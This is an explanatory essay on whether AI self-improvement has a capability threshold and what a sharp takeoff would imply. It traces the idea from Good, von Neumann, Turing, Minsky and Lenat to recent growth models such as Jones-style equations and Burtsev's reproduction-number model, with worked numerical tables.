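# Does intelligence improvement have a threshold, and what would a sharp takeoff say about intelligence?

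## What would it mean for intelligence improvement to have a threshold?

AI developers already use AI systems to help build better AI systems. If the better systems are also better at this work, each improvement may make the next one easier to find. Some researchers think there is a threshold of capability below which each improvement leads only to a smaller one, so the process fades out, and above which each leads to a larger one, so the gains compound. Others doubt that such a threshold exists and expect AI to contribute a little more to its own development each year.

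The loop in which AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more, is called recursive self-improvement. Despite the word "self", humans may still be part of the loop and may even do most of the work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term both for a system that rewrites its own files and for one that helps build an entirely new system. He uses it whether the gains explode, speed progress up by some multiple, or "quickly fizzle out". This broad definition is useful because people who agree that the loop exists still disagree about which of these outcomes it will lead to.

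### Good's argument and its missing quantity

The classic argument for an explosive outcome comes from a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. (Turing and John von Neumann had voiced related ideas earlier.) It takes up only a few sentences, and its steps are these:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
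2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn, and so on.
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 4 is only implicit in Good's text, as Ord points out. Step 3 looks reasonable if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. That machine is better at design than people are, so it should be able to design a better machine than the one they designed, which is the machine itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor. If we accept all of this, we get a series of machines, each better than the one before.

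Machines could keep improving forever without an intelligence explosion. Suppose they score 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine improves on its predecessor, but none reaches 200. Good's argument for an explosion works only if each machine improves on the last by enough, which Good assumes.

In the 1965 paper, Good thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the cost would get them an ultraintelligent one. This guess concerns the cost of the first ultraintelligent machine and leaves open how much its successors would improve on it. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had considered that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", because a brain with too many neurons might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as oversized businesses do.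 He preferred other explanations of why people are not cleverer, such as that a bigger head would make us top-heavy, and he bet against a ceiling, calling it "odds on" that none exists.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the returns on reinvesting cognitive improvements in further improvement as the key issue. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who stated the needed premise as a "proportionality thesis": an increase in a system's intelligence yields the same increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If "the same increase" means an equal amount, the series runs 100, 110, 120, 130 and continues without end, but it does not accelerate from one machine to the next.

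Whether gains compound depends on the reproduction number, which is how much further improvement one unit of improvement produces in the next round, given that further advances may be harder to find. Gains compound if this number is above 1. If it is below 1, the loop stalls, meaning that the improvements get smaller each round and the total approaches a limit. Yudkowsky calls this case the "intelligence fizzle". The argument he gives for expecting it is that most interesting computational tasks require exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so a system that reinvests its gains soon has almost nothing new to reinvest.

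### Large, fast and sharp

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People call takeoffs large, fast or sharp, often as though the words meant the same thing.

Size is how far the improvement goes, and speed is how long it takes. For Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), an intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, so a process that took a century could qualify. The *Superintelligence FAQ* instead sorts takeoffs by speed, based on how quickly AI passes from below human ability to above it.

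In a sharp takeoff, the rate of progress rises abruptly compared with the earlier trend, so a takeoff can be fast without being sharp. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* illustrates this with world economic output over the past 10,000 years. On the scale of millennia, the industrial revolution seems sudden, yet a single accelerating curve fits the whole record. If AI continued such a curve, progress could be extremely fast without departing from the earlier trend.

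Good himself moves between these ideas. In a 1962 footnote, he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than anything before in any science, which is a claim about speed. But in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he had guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size", and inferred that the world would pass very quickly from having no good machines to having plenty of superb ones. That is much closer to a sharp takeoff, and it depends on a premise about a critical level that is not in the 1965 argument.

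A change in speed does not require a compounding loop, either. Ord imagines that AI assistance makes everything happen ten times faster, so each year brings a decade of the old progress but the underlying curve keeps its shape. The takeoff would be fast but not sharp if this speedup were phased in over twenty years. It would also be sharp if the speedup arrived in a single month, even though each gain would lead to no more further gains than before.

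### A worked example

Suppose that a single number measures capability and that progress comes in rounds. Each gain leads to another in the next round, and the reproduction number is the size of the new gain divided by the size of the previous one. It is 0.5 while capability is below 10 and 1.2 when capability is 10 or above. Laboratories A and B both start at 8, but A's first gain is 0.5 and B's is 1.5.

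| Round | A: gain | A: capability | B: gain | B: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 8 | – | 8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 8.75 | 0.75 | 10.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 8.875 | 0.9 | 11.15 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 8.938 | 1.08 | 12.23 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 8.969 | 1.296 | 13.53 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 8.984 | 1.555 | 15.08 |

A's gains add up to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, which approaches 1, so its capability levels off at 9. B's second gain is also half its first, because 9.5 is below 10. But that gain takes B to 10.25, and from then on each gain is larger than the last: 0.9, 1.08, 1.296 and so on without limit, for as long as the rule holds.

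An observer who stopped watching B after round two would have seen its gains halve and could reasonably have forecast a stall at 11. Up to that point, the two laboratories' records look alike except in scale. The outcome depends on whether the first gain exceeds 1. Halving gains add up to twice the first one, so B needs a first gain of more than 1 to get from 8 past 10.

A third laboratory, with a first gain of 1.01, crosses the threshold in round seven, when it gains only about 0.016. Its gains compound after that, but it takes another 23 rounds before a single round brings as much as the first did. The example also makes the change more abrupt than it has to be, because the reproduction number jumps from 0.5 to 1.2 at level 10. If the number rose gradually from 0.98 to 1.02 as capability increased, there would still be a threshold, but nothing abrupt would happen there. Burtsev (2026),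 in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result in a formal model of AI research, where a loop whose reproduction number has only just passed 1 may be hard to distinguish from ordinary acceleration.

The table also doesn't specify the generation time, which is how long one full round of the loop takes. B needs six rounds to get from 8 to 15, which is six years if a round takes a year and six weeks if it takes a week. Yudkowsky gives a physical example. In the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 others, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged with a delay. If the neutrons that fission releases at once had been enough to produce the same 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

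The example also relies on a scale of capability, and no agreed scale exists. The choice of scale can affect whether gains appear to grow. Scores of 10, 100 and 1,000 show growing gains, but their logarithms are 1, 2 and 3, which show equal gains. Whether progress stalls depends less on the scale. Ord observes that if a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm, so switching between those two scales cannot turn endless growth into a stall. Burtsev limits the problem by measuring the falling cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, which he offers as a local measure of research capability, not a universal measure of intelligence.

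### Two thresholds that are easy to confuse

Level 10 in the example is both a loop threshold and a capability threshold. The loop threshold is the point where the reproduction number crosses 1, whatever the system's capability is at that point. A capability threshold is a level of capability below which the reproduction number is always less than 1 and above which it is always greater than 1. The two coincide here only because the reproduction number in the example depends only on capability.

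A loop can cross its threshold without there being a capability threshold, if the reproduction number is the same at every level of capability. Suppose the number is 0.5 at every level because most of the AI's ideas get stuck waiting for human review. The laboratory then builds a much better system for testing ideas, which raises the number to 1.2 at every level and takes the loop past its threshold of 1. Successive gains would then be 0.5, 0.6, 0.72 and so on, whether the laboratory was at level 8 or level 3.

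Judging by Burtsev's model, this worry is realistic. In the model, the reproduction number depends on how strongly better AI raises research productivity, what share of that potential survives the development process, and how quickly further progress gets harder. The second factor depends on the organisation as much as on the AI. The share can be low for a highly autonomous system whose work keeps failing evaluation, and high for a process full of human researchers who check and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently. Burtsev concludes that the threshold need not be crossed at any particular level of capability.

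Improvement can also compound across several laboratories when no single one could sustain it. Suppose a gain of 1 at either of two laboratories leads to a further gain of 0.6 there and, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs, 0.6 at the other. Each laboratory would stall on its own, but when they are connected every gain of 1 leads to a further 1.2 across the two, so the gains compound.

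Compounding gains are evidence that the loop has passed its threshold, but not yet evidence of a capability threshold. Capability will probably have risen in the meantime, but testing may also have improved, or exchange between laboratories increased, and any of these changes could have caused the compounding. To establish a capability threshold, one would have to find that less capable systems have a reproduction number under 1 and more capable ones a number over 1 when the rest of the research process stays the same. If a capability threshold does exist, a loop's reproduction number rises above 1 when its systems pass that threshold.

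Some proposals concern capability in the required sense. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) suggest that fully autonomous self-improvement requires introspection, a system's capacity to simulate its own operations and evaluate changes to them. Without it, improvement may stay partial, depend on outside help, or decay. They offer introspection only as a candidate *necessary* condition. This covers only the part of a threshold claim about systems below the threshold, since a system with introspection could still stall for some other reason.

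### Human level, and the levels in safety policies

Human-level ability has the opposite defect. According to Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, many people believe that an intelligence explosion will begin once machines can do any cognitive task as well as a human, because they can then take over the design of their successors. At most, this makes human-level ability *sufficient* for rapid improvement. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains that the older arguments imply very fast progress by the time AI surpasses humans in all the relevant abilities, but leave open how the rate climbs before then. A break in the trend requires the further claim that systems just below some level "fizzle out" when they try to design better AI, while systems just above it keep going. That claim needs its own justification. The level, if there is one, could be well below human ability,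 above it, or at an odd mixture of skills that no human has. Burtsev stipulates where "general" and "super" intelligence fall on his capability scale, but his growth equations do not refer to those points, so reaching one does not by itself change how capability grows.

AI companies' safety policies also contain capability levels, but these are decision rules. A company commits to adding safeguards, restricting access or pausing to reassess when its systems reach a certain capability. Ord mentions enforced pauses at set capability levels as one possible restriction on recursive self-improvement. Choosing a level for that purpose is a judgement about danger and about how much warning people need. It can be a sensible judgement even if improvement is perfectly smooth, much as a speed limit of 70 miles an hour makes sense even though cars don't suddenly behave differently at that speed. The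 presence of a level in a company's policy therefore doesn't confirm that capability growth has a threshold there.

Two questions remain. Is there a level of capability below which improvements in intelligence fade and above which they compound? And if a sharp takeoff happened, what would it imply about intelligence?

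## Where did the idea of a critical level come from?

In 1959, Good guessed that a mechanical brain would have to come near a "critical size", a phrase John von Neumann had used ten years earlier in lectures on machines that build other machines. Turing published a similar idea in 1950, and Marvin Minsky, Douglas Lenat and Eliezer Yudkowsky later proposed their own versions. All of them describe something that fades below a certain level and grows above it, but they disagree about what has to reach that level.

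### Machines that build machines

Von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to design the early electronic computers, gave five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. The recording came out badly and he died before he could revise the text, so *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966) is partly a reconstruction by his editor, Arthur Burks. In these lectures, an automaton can be a computer, a machine tool or a living organism.

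Von Neumann proposed a critical level to reconcile two observations that seem to contradict each other. The first is that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. Apparently it has to be, because an automaton that builds another must contain a full description of the other as well as rules for doing the work, which implies that each generation of machines should be simpler than the one before. The second is that organisms reproduce without getting simpler, and over evolutionary time their descendants have become far more elaborate. He supposed that automata below some minimum number of parts can build only simpler automata, while those above it can build others as complex as themselves or more so, and that this process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive".

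To show that machines need not degenerate, he described one that reproduces itself. It floats among an unlimited supply of spare parts and carries a tape with a coded description on it. It has three units:

1. Unit A builds any machine from its description and uses up the description as it goes.
2. Unit B turns one description into two copies.
3. Unit C controls the other two. It makes B copy the description and A build from one copy, then ties the remaining copy to the new machine and cuts them loose.

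If the tape describes A, B and C themselves, the machine builds a second A, B and C and sends it off with a tape of its own. If B makes a third copy of the tape, the parent can keep one too. A follows the description as instructions while B only copies it, so the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on for ever. Copying a tape is also much easier than copying a machine, because a tape is a single line of symbols while a machine's parts connect in every direction.

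So far the offspring only equals the parent. Von Neumann then adds a description of any other machine, D, to the tape. A, B and C build a child that includes D, so the child has more parts than its parent. But the extra complexity was already on the tape, and he accepts that a description is as complex as the thing it describes. New complexity has to come from changes to the tape. A random change to the description of D gives the next generation a different D, which its descendants inherit, but a change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the next generation sterile.

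The construction supports only part of the threshold claim. It shows that a machine can pass on everything it has, so an improvement from any source need not be lost in the next generation. It doesn't show that improvements will occur, let alone faster and faster. In a manuscript he began in 1952, von Neumann promised positive answers on whether automata can build other automata and reproduce themselves. He thought the question of whether they can progress from less efficient types to more efficient ones first needed a clearer formulation. Being above his critical size also doesn't require intelligence, since bacteria reproduce and evolve and so must be above it.

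He also never defined exactly what has to reach the critical size. He called it "complication", by which he meant how involved a thing's operations are, rather than how involved the thing itself is. He had no measure of this, so he counted parts instead. He guessed that the critical number was in the millions, but said he had no good estimate. He thought the right definition would come only after people had studied more examples in detail, as had happened with energy and entropy in physics. A later paper, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, makes the degenerative side of the claim precise. It replaces complication with a "generation rank" and proves that in most cases this rank falls from parent to descendant. However, the rank concerns an entity's capacity to produce others like itself, which is very different from intelligence.

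### Ideas in an atomic pile

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replies to Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what we tell it to do. Lovelace had written about Charles Babbage's planned computer in the 1840s. Turing grants that one could say a person "injects" an idea into a machine, which responds briefly and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He then offers a second comparison, with an atomic pile.

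A pile was an early nuclear reactor, a stack of uranium and a material, such as graphite, that slows neutrons. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, it typically releases two or three more. Some of these split other nuclei, and the rest escape through the surface or are absorbed by other atoms. A small pile has a lot of surface for its volume, so it loses a large share of its neutrons, and each one leads on average to fewer than one other. A neutron entering from outside then causes a disturbance that dies away. A larger pile loses a smaller share. Above the critical size, each neutron leads on average to more than one other, and the disturbance grows until, in Turing's version, it destroys the pile.

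Turing thought that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that they produce, on average, less than one idea in reply to each idea they receive. He thought a small proportion are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory of secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas. Animal minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He then asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine.

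This puts the critical level inside the human range, so it can't be the same as human-level ability. It also has little to do with self-improvement. Ideas multiply in a supercritical mind, but the mind need not get any better at having them, just as neutrons don't make a pile bigger. The divide is less stark than the word "critical" suggests, because a mind just below the level would still look very productive. If each idea provokes 0.9 others on average, one new idea leads to nine more before the train of thought dies out (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on). At 0.99, it leads to 99.

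Turing did not claim to have evidence. He called the passage one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" and said it was not a convincing argument.

### Programs that understand themselves

A year later, Good wrote in a book review, quoted on the page *recursive self-improvement*, that machines would probably go from being people's intellectual inferiors to their superiors once a machine could do its own programming. Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, stated a more specific condition in a September 1966 article. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the relevant passage.

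Minsky argued that a program can improve itself substantially only if it has at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and can recognise an improvement when it finds one. The programs of 1966 were "not quite smart enough". They could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, which is the software equivalent of von Neumann's degenerative case. Minsky expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin once people had written programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement.

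Minsky's critical condition is self-understanding, which anticipates the proposal by Zhang and colleagues about introspection, which starts from von Neumann's threshold. Like introspection, self-understanding makes sense as a requirement for improvement to begin, but Minsky doesn't say why improvement should then be rapid.

### Cyc, a threshold with a date

Lenat had watched two of his own programs stall. He gave the first, AM, 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for developing them. The second, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours of computing time in half a dozen fields. Both surprised him often before they reached their limits. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs that apply specialists' rules, blamed the small stock of knowledge that the programs had started with. They compared the programs to a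 campfire that goes out because it is too small, and too far from the nearest trees, to start a major blaze. A learner connects new facts to facts it already has, so a program that knows little learns slowly.

Their remedy had three stages. People would first enter a broad base of common-sense knowledge by hand. Once the program had enough of this knowledge, it would learn faster by reading than from manual entry. Finally, when it reached the limit of human knowledge, it would have to do its own research. Lenat had started the first stage in 1984 with a project called Cyc. His team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and wrote down what the writer had assumed readers already knew.

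The critical quantity, then, was the amount of explicit, written-out knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that under a million entries would be enough, which they thought was about all that a person knows. One of the estimates behind this figure was Minsky's, that a person forms four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood, or some 800,000 over the 200,000 hours before the age of 21. Entering the knowledge would take two centuries of human labour, spread over about ten years, and 50 million dollars. The reading stage would take roughly another ten years and end in a system with knowledge as broad and deep as a human's. They thought it might be possible to carry out the programme before 2000, although they called the evidence for that only "suggestive".

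In the graph that goes with the argument, the rate of entering knowledge by hand stays roughly level, while the rate at which a program can learn rises as it knows more. The threshold is the point where the two lines cross and learning becomes the faster way to add knowledge. The program itself would not change abruptly there. Lenat and Feigenbaum did not promise an explosion afterwards. Beyond the edge of human knowledge a program has nothing left to read, and they wrote that no one would know whether discovery then speeds up or slows down until a program got there.

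By their timetable, reading should have taken over in the mid-1990s. Lenat (1995) reported working prototype applications, but his team had still built Cyc without relying on machine learning or natural language understanding. In 2009, Curtis, Baxter and colleagues at Cycorp, the company that now ran the project, presented a prototype that acquired knowledge from text in *Methods of Rule Acquisition in the TextLearner System*. The prototype came out of a research programme to determine whether this was feasible at all, a quarter of a century after Cyc began. Knight later reported in *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* that after 31 years the people behind Cyc considered it ready for use, though by the original timetable it should long before then have reached the limits of human knowledge by reading.

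The forecast failed, though to its credit it was specific enough to be proved wrong. Its failure is evidence against the combined claim that a million or so hand-entered items, stored as explicit symbols and used with kinds of reasoning already known in 1987, would be enough for reading to take over from hand entry within a decade. We can't tell from the failure which part of that claim was wrong. The critical amount might have been ten times larger, or the bottleneck might have been skill with language, which adding more facts would not provide. Someone who still believes in the threshold can always move it higher, but each move makes the claim harder to test.

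Large language models later provided evidence against the theory, because they picked up broad knowledge by training on text, without first being given a hand-built store of common sense. Lenat and Feigenbaum had said that learning would not be an effective way to reach the stage where learning speeds up. They listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the wishes of colleagues who hoped for an elegant shortcut. It is still an open question whether neural networks have another kind of threshold, in their size or in the amount of data they train on.

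### The return on thinking

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued that the question depends on a rate of return, meaning how much further cognitive work a system gets back for each unit it puts into improving its own thinking. He first made this argument in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as a book, and then developed it at more length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

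This return is the reproduction number in economic terms, and defining the critical level by return instead of size is an advance. Von Neumann's parts, Minsky's self-understanding and Lenat's stock of facts all become possible causes of a high return. Each is a threshold for compounding only if it raises the return above 1, which has to be shown in each case.

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky also argued that middling outcomes are unlikely. Progress can be fairly steady as long as human brains do the improving and stay much the same themselves. Once a system improves itself, he expected progress either to peter out or to take off, because anything in between requires returns to diminish at just the right rate. This argument is convincing if the return is a fixed number, since a number picked at random will hardly ever be exactly 1, but it is less convincing if something pushes the return back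 towards 1 whenever it moves away from it. Reactor operators do this by moving control rods in and out, which keeps their reactors running at a steady level for months.

His model for the threshold was the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each layer the builders stacked raised the average number of neutrons that one neutron led to. While that number was below 1, every burst of neutrons died away. When they finally let the pile run, the number was 1.0006. A tiny increase had turned decay into growth, without any jump in what the builders added.

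The delayed neutrons that kept this growth slow make up only about 0.65 per cent of the total in uranium-235. They come from unstable fragments of the split nucleus and emerge seconds or even a minute after the others, which are called prompt neutrons. Without the delayed neutrons, the number would have been about 0.994 instead of 1.0006. The prompt neutrons alone could not have kept the reaction going, so its growth had to wait for the delayed ones. Growth speeds up violently at a second, slightly higher level, which physicists call prompt critical, where the prompt neutrons sustain the reaction by themselves.

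For AI, this suggests that gains could begin to compound before they become fast. Suppose most steps of a research loop take minutes, but the loop gets above 1 only with a step that takes months, such as building new chips. Its gains will compound at roughly the pace of the slow step. If the fast steps later become enough to keep the loop above 1 on their own, the pace could increase abruptly, long after the loop crossed its threshold.

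The comparison breaks down because a system that improves itself changes the ability on which its next return depends, and also uses up the easiest improvements as it goes. Its number could therefore rise or fall with every round. The builders of the pile could set the number and expect it to stay the same, because neutrons do not change the pile's design.

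## When does a self-improvement loop compound, and when does it fade?

The simplest loop to analyse has the same reproduction number, k, in every round. If the first gain is 1, the gains are 1, k, k², k³ and so on. When k is below 1, they add up to 1/(1−k), which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. When k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

The formula describes a loop that gets a single push, but the people who work on AI research push it forward every day. Suppose they contribute one unit of progress per round themselves and k is 0.9. Progress in each round is then 1 plus 0.9 times the progress of the round before, so it climbs towards 10 units per round and levels off. A loop below the threshold can therefore make research ten times as fast, but it can't keep going by itself. If the researchers all left at that point, the loop would produce about 90 more units in total,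 in ever smaller amounts.

The formula also holds only if k stays constant. If k rises towards 1, the total can grow without limit even though each gain is smaller than the last. For example, gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually add up to more than any number, although the total takes 12,367 rounds to pass 10.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that a system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose a system works on itself with an effort proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, doubling the intelligence doubles the rate of improvement, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance doubles as well, the rate stays the same, and if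 it quadruples, the rate halves.

Bostrom also defined a "crossover", the point after which the system's own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's. This differs from the loop threshold, and a system can pass either one first. When k is 0.9 and progress has levelled off at 10 units a round, the loop supplies nine of the ten units, so the system is far past the crossover, yet its gains would fade if people stopped contributing. When k is 1.2 and the loop has only just started, people still do most of the work, but the gains already compound.

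### More researchers against harder ideas

Economists have a standard way to compare growing effort with growing difficulty. Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain economic growth, and Ord sets out how later writers applied it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A means getting the same work out of half the computing power. Then

growth in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

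Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers get only about 74 per cent more done. The exponent β, which is above 0, measures how quickly research gets harder as A grows. Dividing both sides by A shows that percentage growth is proportional to L^λ × A^(−β). If the number of researchers is fixed and β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts percentage growth by about 29 per cent.

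Now suppose AI systems do all the research. Research labour, L, is then C × A, where C is the computing power that runs the systems and A is their efficiency. This substitution changes the power of A in the equation from 1−β to 1+λ−β, so percentage growth becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, percentage growth rises as A rises, and A outpaces any exponential. If λ is smaller than β, percentage growth falls as A rises. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

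For example, suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. Each doubling then takes about 81 per cent as long as the one before. The first ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take 28 months, and the infinitely many doublings after that would take another four months in total. If we swap the two exponents, each doubling takes 23 per cent longer than the last, and the first ten take 15 years.

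Eth and Davidson (2025) derive the condition another way in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In their toy model, AI systems write papers, and enough papers double the number of systems that the same hardware can run. Each system writes one paper a month, and the first doubling needs two papers, so starting with one system, it takes two months. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the next ones take 3 months and 4.5 months, which they call a fizzle. If each needs only one and a half times as many, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and so on. These times form a geometric series with k at 0.75, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 2/(1−0.75), or 8 months. The dividing line is where each doubling needs twice as many papers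 as the last, which corresponds to r = 1.

This r is the ratio λ/β. Suppose research labour L and efficiency A both grow at steady percentage rates. A^β then has to grow at the same rate as L^λ. When L doubles, the total research done so far also doubles, and A has to rise by a factor of 2^(λ/β), which is λ/β doublings. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, uses the same ratio and also calls it r. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* states that if research is fully automated and computing power is constant, efficiency goes to infinity at a finite date if and only if r is above 1.

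Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β, while Eth and Davidson use it for λ/β. The dividing line is 1 for both, because each is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but away from that line their values usually differ. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, Eth and Davidson's r is 1.6 and Ord's is 1.3.

A fizzle in this model is less final than the stall in the geometric series, because the doublings take longer and longer but never stop. The early ones can also be quick. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in about ten months, which an observer might well call an explosion.

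As long as λ and β are constants, the model has no capability threshold. The condition λ > β doesn't depend on A, so a loop meets it at every level of A or at none. The model also starts when AI can already do all of the research, so it leaves out the earlier period, when capability might affect whether the loop compounds. Eth and Davidson don't expect r to stay constant, since it has to reach 0 at the physical limits of what fixed hardware can do. Those limits would end an explosion, but they are no reason to expect one to begin at a particular level of capability.

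The growth in this model is also in the number of researchers, not in their intelligence. Ord calls it a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. That is reasonable if extra intelligence is worth the effort of producing it. But the model doesn't show how quickly a system gets more intelligent, which is what Good's argument was about.

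### Weak links in the loop

The condition λ > β assumes that 1 per cent more efficient software is worth 1 per cent more researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, drop this assumption and follow the effect round the loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Growth in efficiency accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is above 1:

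1. The return to research, which in Jones's equation is λ/β.
2. The elasticity of research effort to AI capability.
3. The elasticity of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency.

Eth and Davidson's condition is the special case where the last two numbers multiply to 1. If they multiply to only 0.5, for example because AI can't yet do some kinds of research well, a return to research of 1.6 gives a product of 0.8 and growth slows. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the product is below 1 for now. The calculation also applies to partial automation, and the product may not exceed 1 even with full automation.

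Any of these numbers can change. Suppose that training a model takes two steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Each time AI halves the computing power that step needs, the total falls from 100 to 75, then to 62.5 and 56.25, but it can never fall below 50. At first, a 1 per cent cut to the improvable step reduces the total by half a per cent. After two halvings, the same percentage cut reduces the total by only a fifth of a per cent. A loop that relies on this kind of training can therefore start above 1 and drop below it even if AI remains just as good at research. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and think that AI's uneven abilities are likely to cause some.

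The condition also covers only the capabilities that help improve algorithms. If AI kept getting better at making training more efficient, but not at running a business or designing a biology experiment, efficiency gains could accelerate with little effect on the rest of the economy. So a measured product well above 1 would not by itself show that AI was on its way to outperforming people at everything.

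### A number that rises and falls

In Burtsev's model, yearly progress is the product of three factors. One is a baseline set by people and resources. Another shrinks as the remaining improvements get harder, and the last grows with the capability that AI had some time earlier, since an improvement takes a while to make its way into the next system. Burtsev's reproduction number is χa/σ, and its terms have exact meanings:

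- **a** is the proportional rise in research productivity per unit of extra capability, if nothing gets in the way. If a is 3, a rise of 0.01 in capability makes research about 3 per cent more productive.
- **χ** is the share of this benefit that survives testing, review and integration into the next system. It lies between 0 and 1.
- **σ** is the proportional fall in the productivity of research per unit of extra capability, because the easier improvements have gone.

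If χ is 0.88 and σ is 2.5, a rise of 0.01 in capability adds about 2.64 per cent to productivity through the loop and takes away 2.5 per cent, so the reproduction number is 1.06. If there is no delay and all three terms are constant, this is the same as the economists' condition, with χa in place of λ and σ in place of β.

If one of two identical laboratories makes an extra gain through a lucky breakthrough, its lead grows when the number is above 1. When the number is below 1, the lead shrinks even if both laboratories are improving quickly. In the basic model, adding researchers or computing power speeds up progress without changing the number, because it speeds up both the loop's gains and the rise in difficulty.

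Burtsev sets present capability at 0 and the limit of the current research paradigm at 1. He assumes that χ rises along an S-shaped curve as AI gets more capable, with a steepness k of 10 (a different k from the one in the geometric series). He also assumes that difficulty, σ, equals β/(1−capability), so it grows without bound near the limit. In one of his reference cases, a is 3 and β is 2. The table follows from his formula.

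| Capability | χ | χa | σ | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.11 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.88 | 2.64 | 2.50 | 1.06 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 2.98 | 4.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 10.00 | 0.30 |

The number is above 1 only for capability between about 0.11 and 0.30. Below that range, too little of AI's contribution gets through, and above it the remaining improvements are too hard. This is a window rather than a capability threshold, because gains fade on both sides. The window has a lower edge only because Burtsev assumes that χ rises with capability. If χ were 0.88 from the start, the number would start above 1.

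The rate of progress barely changes inside the window. If we leave out the delay, the rate falls by about 2.5 per cent before capability reaches 0.11, recovers by a little under 2 per cent up to 0.30, and then falls again. These changes are too small to detect in a noisy record. The feedback still matters a great deal, because without it the rate would have halved by the time capability reached 0.30.

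Burtsev then varies only a. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, at 0.50, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning much better performance on the same tasks, at 0.80. The years are his own figures, and the ranges follow from his formula.

| a | Capability range where the number is above 1 | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between them |
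|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | none | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | none | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 0 to 0.67 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 0 to 0.87 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

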